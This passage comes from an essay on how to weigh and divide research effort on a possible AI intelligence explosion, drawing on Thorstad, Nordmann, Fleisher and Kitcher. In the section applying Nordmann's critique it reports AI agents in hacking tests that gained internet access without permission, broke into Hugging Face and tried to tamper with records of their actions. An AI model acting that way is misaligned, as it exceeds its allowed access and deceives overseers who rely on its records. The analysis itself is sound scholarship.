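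An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent could have strong evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe and the rest against it, or almost no evidence, divided in the same proportion. The right response differs, because in the second case the government should probably pay for research before it does anything expensive. In Lohn's terms, a range of 10 to 40 per cent could represent a Belief of 0.10 and a Plausibility of 0.40, with the 0.30 between them representing ignorance. He warns that the two numbers are not always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined the views of experts who disagree.

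### Thorstad's challenge to the stakes

People who worry about AI often multiply their probabilities by the value of humanity's whole future. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts high probabilities of catastrophe for the sake of argument and shows that they make that future worth much less. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

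v × (1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose we could halve the risk in this century only. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival. Survival is worth five centuries (this one and the expected four after it), so we gain half a century. If the risk is 2 per cent, we add one point and survival is worth fifty centuries, so we again gain half a century. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is always worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, so removing all of it is worth only one century. Each percentage point of reduction is worth less when the risk is high. It is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent and half a century when the risk is 2 per cent.

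The later version, *High risk, low reward*, considers whether a growing civilization would change this. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. At a risk of 0.2 per cent, the same proportional reduction is worth 50 times as much in the first case and nearly 50,000 times as much in the second. Reducing risk is therefore enormously valuable only if the risk is low in most centuries, which is hard to reconcile with believing that the present risk is very high.

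The two beliefs are compatible if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives for long enough. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of the future after the danger has passed. The part before the plus sign can never exceed v, so a very large total has to come from V_safe. Take a risk of 20 per cent that later falls to 0.1 per cent, and remove a tenth of it this century. The gain is 20 centuries if the danger lasts one century, about 3 if it lasts ten, and 0.4 if it lasts twenty. If the later risk is 1 per cent instead of 0.1, all but the last of these gains fall by nearly nine tenths or more than eight tenths.

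Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion will disagree, because they think very capable AI could end the period of danger within decades. But that is a further claim, which needs its own probability. Someone who gives it a probability of 10 per cent, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 per cent, should value the same reduction at about 2 centuries rather than 20.

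Thorstad's argument greatly weakens the case for work on AI but doesn't eliminate it. With a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, preventing extinction saves five centuries of human life on average, or about 70 billion lives at Kosonen's population of 11 billion. Kosonen's $10,000 for AI safety then saves about 7 lives, compared with 2.5 from the malaria charity. If humanity lasted a billion years, it would save several million times as many lives as the charity. The roughly threefold advantage under Thorstad's model is smaller than the likely error in Kosonen's estimate of what the money achieves, so a donor who accepts the model has to look closely at that estimate before choosing. The researcher has to check her figure of 100 units in the same way, and she can rely on it only if most of the good it represents would come within the next few centuries.

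## The objection that the scenario may never happen

At a credence of 36 per cent, the researcher would spend two years planning for something she expects not to happen. The best-known objection to this kind of work comes from a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic and molecular scale. In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007) criticized ethicists for debating whether people would have a right to mind-expanding implants or unlimited lifespans when nobody knew how to provide either. He blamed the opponents of these technologies as much as the enthusiasts, since both had accepted that they were coming.

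### Nordmann's three arguments

Nordmann first objects that such debates drop the word "if". Someone starts with the possibility of a cure for ageing, for example, and ends by claiming that anyone who opposes the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann accepts that if we could cure ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder. But he thinks it is a mistake to act as if a duty not to withhold it already applied, however remote the cure may be.

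Trend lines make the mistake easier to make. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen. The best rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, similar progress might bring it to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But that date depends on the curve one assumes. If the rate had kept doubling as quickly as before, patients would have reached 150 words a minute by about 2013. If it had kept growing by the same number of letters each year, they would have reached about four words a minute in 2020. Nordmann doubted that any curve applied, because spelling by concentration might not be an early stage of communicating thoughts.

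Nordmann accused Bostrom of a related error, inferring equal probabilities from a lack of certainty. Bostrom had written in 2006 that assuming AI would take thousands of years was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Inferring equal probabilities from uncertainty would be a mistake, but Bostrom's advice doesn't depend on it, because a possibility can deserve some attention at far less than even odds.

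Nordmann's second argument is that ethical concern is scarce and people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. He contrasts these futures with global warming, where politicians and the public looked for ways to slow the trend only after they were satisfied that it was real, or at least highly plausible. They reached that conclusion without assuming any scientific breakthroughs.

Third, Nordmann argues that some of the questions make no sense. We can imagine playing the piano better because we know what practice does, but we have no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. People avoid this difficulty by treating a human being as a set of separate functions, such as intelligence and strength, and asking for more of each. He thinks they are then discussing a technical system rather than a person.

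### Roache's reply and the argument from opportunity cost

*Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, reconstructs the philosopher Rebecca Roache's 2008 reply to Nordmann. She argues that some speculative possibilities would do great good or great harm, and that we need ethical analysis to tell which to pursue and which to avoid. We should consider them before they arrive, or ethicists will be left to deal with problems that have already occurred. Roache would not exclude even possibilities known to be very unlikely. She points out that people will send a rescue team to look for a child lost in a cave even if the team will probably not find the child alive.

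King and colleagues object that this argument would oblige ethicists to evaluate every imaginable future. That worry is exaggerated, because we can usually reject a far-fetched future without studying it closely. King and colleagues also change the example so that several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers. They argue that the rescuers should go where they are most likely to succeed. That is right if each cave holds one child. But suppose one cave holds a single child with a 50 per cent chance of rescue, and another holds ten children with a 10 per cent chance that all will be saved. The rescuers would save half a child on average in the first cave and one child in the second, so they can't choose a cave by probability alone.

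King and colleagues have a better answer to another of Roache's examples. She had argued that bacteria resistant to every antibiotic were a future problem that deserved work now. They reply that resistant bacteria already kill patients, so an alternative to antibiotics would be useful today as well as later. As a compromise, they conclude that ethicists may consider speculative possibilities but should weigh them against current problems and, other things being equal, prefer the current ones.

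Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, restated the objection in terms of what researchers could have studied instead. Within six years, the study of nanotechnology's ethics and social effects had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers, but most of the ethics concerned distant prospects such as machines that read thoughts. Few ethicists were studying deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and personalities. One book's editors had argued that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this comparison leaves out the questions ethicists neglect in the meantime. They also wanted people to check whether a promise was plausible before debating its consequences, and noted that hardly anyone had an incentive to do so.

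Opportunity cost is a good objection, but the researcher has already accounted for it by comparing her plans with the reliability work. Someone who says only that the explosion may never happen has not shown that her time would be better spent elsewhere.

Later defenders of speculation distinguish its uses. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, argue that imagined technologies can draw attention to present problems. Nobody can yet replace pregnancy with an artificial placenta, but imagining one in today's hospitals shows the danger of treating a pregnant woman and her fetus as opponents. Speculation can also prepare for later practical work, or be worth doing for its own sake. They ask authors to state clearly where a speculation's value comes from and not to treat the technology as inevitable, a rule Nordmann could accept. *Dirty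 Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation about computing can raise questions nobody would otherwise ask.

Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, objects that Nordmann equates anticipation with prediction, when people can also anticipate by exploring several futures or asking how plausible and desirable a promised future is. Urueña also discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to influence early, when we know least about its effects. Waiting for good evidence therefore makes a technology harder to influence, a drawback that Nordmann and Rip leave out of their comparison.

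An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School proposes that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more the work should stay theoretical and avoid practical recommendations. This is sensible advice about detailed plans, but some recommendations depend very little on the details. For example, a government doesn't need to know what an intelligence explosion would look like to require companies to report how much of their research AI does.

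### Applying the critique to an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues mostly write about an explosion conditionally. The title of their paper is a question that begins "What if", they describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed, and they write about what an explosion "would" do. They also explain that its effects might be milder than they fear, because even superhuman AI systems might have to wait for experiments, regulators and supplies of specialized materials.

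They are less careful in two places. Their abstract states that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years, but part of the support for this in the body of the paper is a "tentative" extrapolation, in which AI would be able to automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Two years of growth would multiply it by 256 at the recent rate but only by about 11 at the older one. The extrapolation has the same weakness as the workshop's forecast, although software tasks are much closer to AI research than spelling out letters is to communicating thoughts.

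Chan and colleagues also go from saying that the scenario could happen to saying that policymakers should act urgently, because the stakes are high and the time to act may be short, without giving a probability. That omission hardly matters for measures that take few resources, such as contingency plans, but it matters a great deal for limits on how fast companies may develop AI, which they also ask policymakers to consider.

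Still, Chan and colleagues' first urgent priority is to find out whether the "if" is true. Companies would report how much computing power, data and hard-to-automate tasks hold back their research, and how fast their systems are improving. This is very similar to what Nordmann praised in the response to global warming. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them only as evidence of benefits and risks emerges, so the policy itself stays conditional.

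Nordmann suggested judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by whether the scenario justifies research that somebody is already funding. An intelligence explosion comes close to passing this test. The leading AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Chan and colleagues report that they are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This makes the companies' aim a proper subject for ethics now, but it doesn't show that they will achieve it or that an explosion would follow.

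The argument about unintelligible questions has little force against the researcher's plans. They are about which official should receive a company's warning and what that official may do in the first week, and those questions make sense. The argument does apply to some of the literature. When Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times John Maynard Keynes, he multiplied one man's usefulness, which is the kind of reasoning that Nordmann distrusted. Perhaps nobody can say whether life among such machines would be better than ours.

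One of Nordmann's examples of a premature debate was about AI. The futurologist Ian Pearson and many others had proposed that if machines came to act more and more independently, criminal codes would have to hold them responsible. Nineteen years later, much of that condition has been met. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents separate tests of their hacking skills. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

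The "then" has held up less well. Chan and colleagues' proposals place nearly all the new duties on companies and governments. The closest they come to Pearson's idea is a suggestion that governments might require the AI systems they use to follow the law. How to punish a machine is not central to these proposals, so a lawyer preparing for them in 2007 would have done more useful work on who should answer for harm that nobody ordered. It seems possible to foresee that a subject will matter without foreseeing which questions about it will. One example can't show how often this happens, and choosing a prediction because it came partly true exaggerates the success of speculation. Nordmann's list also included unlimited lifespans and an age of abundance brought about by molecular manufacturing, and neither has arrived.

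### What is left if no explosion comes

Work on a scenario may still be useful if the scenario never occurs. In 1999 Francis Collins, a leader of the project to decode the human genome, imagined a doctor in 2010 giving a healthy 23-year-old a battery of genetic tests and prescribing preventive drugs based on the results. King and colleagues report that medicine had not reached this point by 2010. But the project had dedicated 5 per cent of its budget to ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether employers and insurers could use genetic information, and that work helped people draw up guidelines and laws that were useful even though the predicted dates were wrong.

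Speculating about a scenario that never happens can do harm as well as waste effort. In 1986 Eric Drexler described tiny machines that might copy themselves until they had turned the world into "grey goo". He later acknowledged that manufacturing at that scale doesn't need self-copying machines, and complained that the old fears were interfering with research. King and colleagues think the scenario probably also drew attention away from more useful questions, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic.

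The kinds of work she might choose differ in how much they would leave. (Alignment methods are ways of making AI systems do what their developers intend.)

| Work | Use if an explosion comes | Use if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI research | Gives early warning and shows what could slow the acceleration | Shows what is holding progress back, and whether other preparations can stop |
| Security | Makes it harder to steal the systems or for them to escape | Protects companies and the public from thieves and badly contained agents |
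| General alignment methods | Help if they still work when AI systems build their successors | Make everyday AI systems more trustworthy |
| Plans specific to an explosion | Tell officials what to do when they have little time | Give officials some practice for other emergencies |

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that security work is useful even if no explosion happens, since the agents escaped their test without one. It is less clear that general alignment methods would be useful both with and without an explosion. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults as AI takes over more of the research, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems. A method that depends on people checking an AI system's work might therefore work well for years in ordinary use but fail in an explosion, and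 so lack the advantage of having two uses.

Suppose a security project would do 60 units of good in an explosion and 15 otherwise (again, these figures are invented). At a credence of p, its expected value is 15 + 45p units, compared with 100p for the explosion plans and 20 for the reliability work. The reliability work is best below about 11 per cent, the security project between about 11 and 27 per cent, and the plans above that. At the researcher's 36 per cent, the plans are worth 36 units and the security project about 31. At the 8 per cent that METR's superforecasters gave to a milder acceleration, the plans are worth 8 units and the security project nearly 19.

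She would give up about 5 units by choosing security if 36 per cent is right, and between 1 and 2 if 8 per cent is right. She would give up nothing by choosing the plans if 36 per cent is right, but 12 units if 8 per cent is right. Work with two uses therefore suits someone who doesn't trust her credence, even if it isn't the best choice at the number she finds most likely. It is also less affected by what other teams do. If other teams halved the value of her plans, the security project would be the best of the three at 36 per cent.

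### Narayanan and Kapoor on policies for many futures

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for governments. They consider estimates of the probability of extinction too unreliable to guide policy. Their median outcome is a future in which AI behaves like earlier technologies, but they aren't certain of it, so they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to rely on resilience against catastrophes. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

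Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of resilience measures: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and political capacity that later defences will need, those that help whatever happens to AI, and those that assume AI will remain under human control. Like the researcher's plans, the fourth kind is a bet on one particular future, though a different one.

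A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Three independent defences that each fail 30 per cent of the time are safer than a single barrier that fails 10 per cent of the time, because all three fail together only 2.7 per cent of the time. According to the essay, governments are reluctant to invest in resilience because ordinary policymaking is hard to improve and rules for AI companies are easier to justify than rules for society at large. The essay warns that governments that don't invest may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

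The calculation about three defences assumes that they are independent, which is least likely in an intelligence explosion. If AI systems made several years' progress in a few months, hospitals, banks and electricity networks might all fall behind at once. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the assumptions that make this seem unlikely, which are that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can control it adequately without aligning it. If the paper is right, building resilience is a good policy for most futures but may be too slow for the one that worries the researcher most.

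Still, a government could adopt some policies without deciding who is right about the future, because they appeal to people who expect very different ones. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defences must not slow down while adversaries' ability to attack speeds up. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, also want better medical countermeasures against engineered diseases and AI tools that citizens can use to contest unlawful uses of AI.

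The harder cases are measures such as pausing particular AI research in data centres or checking that countries keep to an agreement on the pace of progress. These would be expensive to use in a normal world but fairly cheap to prepare. However, Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. The researcher's plans should therefore specify who could use such a power, on what evidence, and when it would lapse.

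### Hindsight and lost credibility

If no intelligence explosion happens, people may conclude that a researcher who prepared for one should have known it wouldn't. Cotton-Barratt has pointed out that a sound estimate of 1 per cent will usually look in hindsight as if it should have been zero. The event will fail to happen 99 times in 100, but each failure is almost no evidence that the chance was zero rather than 1 per cent, because it is only about 1.01 times as probable if the chance was zero. Even if someone correctly gave 1 per cent to each of a hundred independent events, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of them happened.

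The researcher's estimate of 36 per cent is only a little easier to check, because a period without an explosion would be only about 1.4 times as likely under a sceptic's estimate of 8 per cent as under hers. It also would not show that her plans were a mistake, because that depends on what she could have known when she chose them.

Hindsight can be just as unfair to sceptics. Now that AI companies are automating parts of their own research, Bostrom's advice to consider intelligent machines looks better than Nordmann's mockery of it. But Nordmann was criticizing an inference, which can be bad even if its conclusion is true.

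Naming a date makes the problem worse. Ord has raised the case of people who name a year that then passes without incident. Someone whose median is 2030 thinks there is an even chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2030, but listeners may remember only the year. If it passes without the event, they may stop listening to the forecaster and to others who gave similar warnings, including those who never named a year.

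Losing credibility would do real harm, and she can include that harm in her calculation. If her plans would reduce the good the field does by L units in a world without an explosion, their expected value falls from 36 to 36 − 0.64L. This is still higher than the expected value of the reliability work unless L exceeds 25. That would be a very large loss for one set of government plans, but perhaps not for a public campaign that promised an explosion by 2030. King and colleagues report that in medicine, the unfulfilled promises of genetics led people to ask whether the money should have gone to reducing smoking and obesity instead.

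She can reduce the loss by making clear in everything she publishes that the scenario is hypothetical. A plan for what a government should do if AI progress triples in speed is not a prediction that it will, so a decade without that speedup wouldn't prove her wrong. She should also state the period her credence covers and how she defines the scenario, because readers who see only a warning may assume a date of their own.

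## Working on a scenario without believing it, and dividing the effort

If the researcher prints her credence of 36 per cent on the first page of her plans, some readers will ask why she spent two years on something she expects not to happen. She can answer with an expected-value calculation. Philosophers of science have reached a similar answer by distinguishing between accepting a hypothesis (treating it as established and building on it) and pursuing it (working on it because the work is worth doing, whether or not one believes it).

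### Acceptance and pursuit

In an 1879 note, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked for the United States Coast Survey, treated the choice of research as an economic problem. Each further measurement of the same quantity costs about as much as the last but removes less error, so eventually the money would be better spent on other research. A laboratory should spend each dollar on the research where it gains most, until another dollar would gain the same in all of them. Peirce later applied this thinking to hypotheses and argued that an unlikely one can deserve to be tested first if the test is cheap.

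A century later Larry Laudan named the "context of pursuit", the stage at which scientists work on promising but unconfirmed ideas. He thought a scientist could reasonably accept the theory with the best record while working on a newer rival that was solving problems faster.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) doubts that the distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it is enough to justify working on the weaker theory. He argues that a scientist who wants true beliefs should pursue the better-supported theory as well as believe it, because working on a theory that is probably false is likely to lead her to more falsehoods. Pursuing the weaker theory starts to look rational only when she has colleagues.

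The first half of this objection doesn't affect the AI researcher, who isn't trying to find out whether an explosion will happen. She wants governments to be ready if one does, and a plan can be good even if nobody needs it. But Kitcher's point about colleagues applies fully to her. Her plans lost half their value when other teams were writing similar ones, even though the explosion was no less likely.

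### Defending what one does not believe

Some philosophers go further and argue that a researcher may publicly defend a theory that she thinks is probably false. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher imagines an entomologist, Ellie, who studies a moth with brightly coloured wings. Her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous, and Ellie thinks they are probably right. But she takes up a newer hypothesis, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, because hardly anyone is working on it. She defends it in print, sometimes asserts that it is true, and admits outside work that she doesn't believe it.

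Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. A person who endorses a theory reasons from it within her field, plans her research around it, feels obliged to defend it and keeps to it despite considerable contrary evidence. She may think it improbable, but she must not know that it is false, and she must aim to advance the inquiry. Her reasons can therefore include facts that aren't evidence for the theory, such as that it is easy to test or that nobody else is working on it, though the second is, if anything, a reason to doubt it. Fleisher doesn't count every useful fact as a reason to endorse a theory. Having a good sandwich shop near the laboratory might improve Ellie's work, but by the standards of entomology it isn't a reason to endorse a theory about moths.

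There is some evidence that inquiry benefits from such people. Fleisher cites experiments in which groups that began by disagreeing, and then argued, were better at finding the truth. He also describes the dispute over whether small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores belong to a separate human species or to modern humans with a disease. Each side looked for new evidence to convince the other and re-examined what everyone had taken for granted. The experiments show that disagreement helps, but not that the people arguing must be more committed than their evidence warrants.

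The obvious objection is that Ellie is being dishonest. Fleisher's *A Defense of Endorsement* replies that researchers make two kinds of assertion. When they report the result of an experiment, they expect others to believe them, so they should believe it themselves. When they answer a question that their field is still disputing, they expect an argument, and nobody is supposed to accept the answer just because they gave it. Fleisher understands sincerity as intending not to deceive, and Ellie deceives nobody if everyone at the conference knows that speakers are advocates. Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* bases this account on a general theory of conversation, in which the meaning of an assertion depends partly on the question the speakers are trying to settle.

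The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson finds this attitude spineless, as when a speaker defends a theory in a talk and then, over drinks, gives it a 40 per cent chance. Fleisher answers that it can take more courage to keep working on a theory when the evidence is against it. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren risked their reputations on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers when nearly all their colleagues disagreed, and they were right. This is a fair defence of persistence, but they could have persisted just as well while saying openly how confident they were.

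Even if Fleisher is right about conferences, his argument gives the AI researcher very little licence to assert what she doesn't believe. He accepts that outsiders may misunderstand an advocate, and says that people who bet, build things or advise on public policy should go by their credences. Her readers are ministers and officials, who would assume she believed an explosion was coming if she told them so. She can still argue as hard as she likes that her plans are the right ones if an explosion begins, because she does believe that.

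Endorsement also seems the wrong attitude to take toward a catastrophic scenario. Fleisher's endorser wants her theory to be true, whereas a researcher studying a catastrophe would be glad to find the scenario false. She only needs to pursue the scenario, which she can do without endorsing it.

The researcher may still find it hard to work for two years on a scenario she doesn't expect to happen. Fleisher treats enthusiasm as a legitimate reason for choosing a project, since people do more of the work they like. If she can work well on her plans only by persuading herself that they will be needed, she should count that against the project. But many people work well without such a belief, including firefighters, who practise for disasters that most of them will never see.

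### How scientists spread themselves between projects

Kitcher asks what would happen if scientists always worked on the theory they believed. He imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence gave the old phlogiston theory of burning a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49. At noon an experiment reversed the figures. Every rational chemist in Europe would have worked on the phlogiston theory until the news arrived, then switched to Lavoisier's. Each would have followed the evidence, but with the theories so close in probability, chemistry would have done better with people working on both.

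In his main model, N scientists are trying to find the structure of a molecule, and two methods are available. If n scientists use a method, its chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly it responds to more of them. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work. The whole group then has the best chance when the number using the first method is

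n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 scientists, k is 0.1, and p is 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 60 per cent. If 53 use it and 47 use the other, the chance is 89.4 per cent.

Kitcher then assumes that the scientists are selfish. They all want the prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If a method has fewer users, each of them has a better chance of the prize should it succeed, so some scientists move to the less promising method. About p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them end up on the better method, which here means a split of 68 and 32. This split gives the group an 88.7 per cent chance of success and nearly all the benefit of ideal planning.

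Slightly too many prize-seekers still choose the better method, because they consider their share of its success and not how much they add to it. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), treats systems of scientific reward as ways to divide resources between research programmes. One scheme he considers rewards each scientist according to her marginal contribution, which is the increase in a project's chance of success when she joins. That contribution falls as a project fills up, so newcomers do better to go elsewhere. He argues that science's actual rule, which gives all the credit to whoever is first, is also well suited to dividing people efficiently.

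The result changes if a project needs a critical mass. In another version of Kitcher's model, the first few people on a method achieve almost nothing, and returns rise quickly only once more have joined. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, with the same 100 scientists and the same two values of p. If everyone is on the better method, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize. One person who moved to the other method alone would have a chance of about 0.1 per cent, so nobody moves. At least eight would have to move together for each of them to gain. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this because their staff follow them. A funder could do the same for a neglected AI scenario by hiring a whole team at once.

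Kitcher acknowledges that his model assumes scientists know how likely each method is to succeed and how that depends on the number of people using it. People choosing between AI scenarios know neither, and they can't see most of what others are doing. A later research project, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, criticizes both Kitcher's model and Strevens's and replaces them with one in which scientists explore an unknown landscape of possible approaches. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that rewarding only the first discovery discourages anyone from checking it, so the efficiency Strevens describes depends on findings being reliable.

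Prizes are an even less dependable incentive for work on AI scenarios. Nobody gives a prize for preparing well for something that didn't happen, and if an intelligence explosion went badly, there might be nobody left to give one. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science also affect how scientists are divided among projects, so the division doesn't depend only on an invisible hand of individual incentives. For AI scenarios, grant-makers and training programmes probably have to do most of the dividing.

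### Keeping a minority view alive

Doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers long before Marshall and Warren's work, but a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea for nearly thirty years. Zollman (2009) uses this history to introduce a model in which scientists choose between treatments, try the one that currently looks better and share their results. Since nobody tries a treatment that looks worse, a run of unlucky results can end research on the better one.

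Sharing results can make it more likely that every laboratory drops a better treatment. Suppose an old treatment is known to work half the time, a new one really works 55 per cent of the time, and three laboratories each try the new one on ten patients. If they pool the thirty results, there is about a 23 per cent chance that the new treatment will have worked in fewer than half of the patients, in which case all three will drop it. If each laboratory looks only at its own results, each has a 26 per cent chance of dropping it, but the chance that all three do is under 2 per cent. At least one usually carries on and can correct the others later.

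Zollman concluded that a community can sometimes do better with fewer lines of communication, because its members disagree for longer. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) finds that this result is fragile, because it depends on the numbers put into the model. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that whatever keeps scientists divided can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it. The more dependable lesson is that somebody should still be testing the unpopular option while the evidence is thin, and that hiding results is a poor way to make this happen.

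Researchers can keep investigating a minority view without anyone stubbornly believing it. *The Mix Matters* uses a similar model to examine rules for belief together with rules for inquiry, and attributes the apparent conflict between listening to one's peers and successful research to how these rules interact. Three laboratories could pool their results and agree that the new treatment has a 40 per cent chance of being better, and one of them could still keep testing it. Likewise, everyone who works on AI could share a credence of 36 per cent in an explosion and do entirely different work.

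### Why effort should follow credence

How many of them should work on the explosion? Suppose that one of two scenarios will happen, that they matter equally, and that work on each has the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, so an extra researcher adds an amount proportional to 1/n when n are already there. If the first scenario has a credence of p and has n of the field's N researchers, one more is worth p/n there and (1 − p)/(N − n) in the other. The field can gain by moving people until these are equal:

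p/n = (1 − p)/(N − n), which gives n/N = p

The share of researchers working on a scenario should therefore equal its credence. Suppose an explosion has a credence of 25 per cent and 10 of 100 researchers are working on it. The next researcher is worth 0.25/10, or 0.025, on the explosion and 0.75/90, or about 0.008, elsewhere. She does three times as much good working on the explosion, even though it is less likely, and this advantage disappears only when 25 researchers are working on it.

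If work on the explosion does twice as much good there as equal work does in the other scenario, because the stakes are higher or the problem easier, p counts double and the share rises from 25 to 40 per cent. This is the only place where leverage enters. (The same proportions appear in Kitcher's paper for another reason. When scientists choose between two rival theories and each wants posterity to remember her as an early champion of the right one, they end up divided in proportion to the theories' probabilities.)

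With logarithmic returns, the loss from a bad division can be measured in staff. A field of 100 that has 10 people on the explosion instead of 25 does as much good, on average, as a well-divided field of 91. The loss is under three people if 36 work on the explosion, and about 45 if only one does. Since little is known about the probability, it is reassuring that a field can be quite wrong about it without losing much, provided that it doesn't almost ignore one of the scenarios.

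The logarithm can't be right for very small numbers of people. If even the easiest version of a problem needs ten people and the scenario's share is three, those three will accomplish nothing, as in Kitcher's version with a critical mass. The field should then either hire ten people for that scenario or spend the money elsewhere.

Proportions also apply to all the work done before a deadline, not to the number of people working today. Suppose there is a 25 per cent credence that AI will transform the world in five years, and otherwise it will do so in ten. A field of 100 researchers has 500 researcher-years in the first five years and another 500 in the next five. Giving the early scenario a quarter of the 1,000 takes 250 researcher-years in the first five years, so half the field should work on it now. If the transformation hasn't happened by then, everyone moves to the later scenario. This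 assumes that work on the later scenario is just as useful if people start it later. That is roughly true of a policy paper but false of training a generation of researchers, which takes years however many people join in.

### One person's plan

The researcher doesn't have to divide her own time in the same proportions. In the field with 10 of 100 people on the explosion, a year of her work is worth 0.025 there and 0.008 elsewhere. A split year is worth about 0.017. Her joining lowers the value of the next person's year only from 0.025 to 0.023, so she has no reason to switch halfway through. The estimate for a split year also leaves out the time she would lose by having to learn two subjects and keep up with both.

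A field can therefore spread its effort across many scenarios even though nearly every researcher specializes, just as a hospital treats many diseases with doctors who each treat a few. People with the same credence may work on different scenarios, so nobody can infer a researcher's credence from the scenario she works on. A funder who pays fifty researchers has to divide them among scenarios, as a field does, because moving all fifty to a neglected scenario would be enough to use up the advantage of working on it.

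Too many people may move if each does the calculation separately. Only 15 need to move to the explosion scenario, but all 90 people working on the other scenario have the same reason to go, and if they all went, nobody would be left working on it. They need to know who else is moving, or at least to move one at a time.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a blog post, proposes a way for individuals to choose which AGI timeline to plan for. ("Argmax" means the option that gives the largest value.) A newcomer writes down her credences for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, she writes the plan she would follow if she were certain of it, estimates how much that plan would reduce the risk, and multiplies the estimate by her credence. She then works towards the plan with the highest result. The post responds to people who came to believe in early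 AGI and immediately dropped everything for projects they had no training for.

This differs from planning for the most likely date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast for the arrival of transformative AI by American presidential term: 28 per cent for the present term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for later. Ord says it would clearly be a mistake to act as if arrival in the next term were certain just because that term has the highest probability.

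Taken literally, the post's procedure also has a flaw, because it counts each plan's value only in the year the plan was made for. The table gives invented values for three plans in each possible year, with credences of 20, 45 and 35 per cent.

| Plan made for | Value if 2027 | Value if 2032 | Value if 2042 | Own year only, times credence | All years, times credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.45 |
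| 2032 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 3.25 |
| 2042 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.1 | 2.55 |

By the short calculation, the plan for 2042 is the best and the plan for 2032 is the worst. But the 2032 plan is clearly the best once the newcomer counts what it would achieve in the other years. The post partly allows for this by suggesting that people blend plans (hence the "~" in its title), but it offers the blend mainly to those who dislike risk. Even someone indifferent to risk should fill in the whole table.

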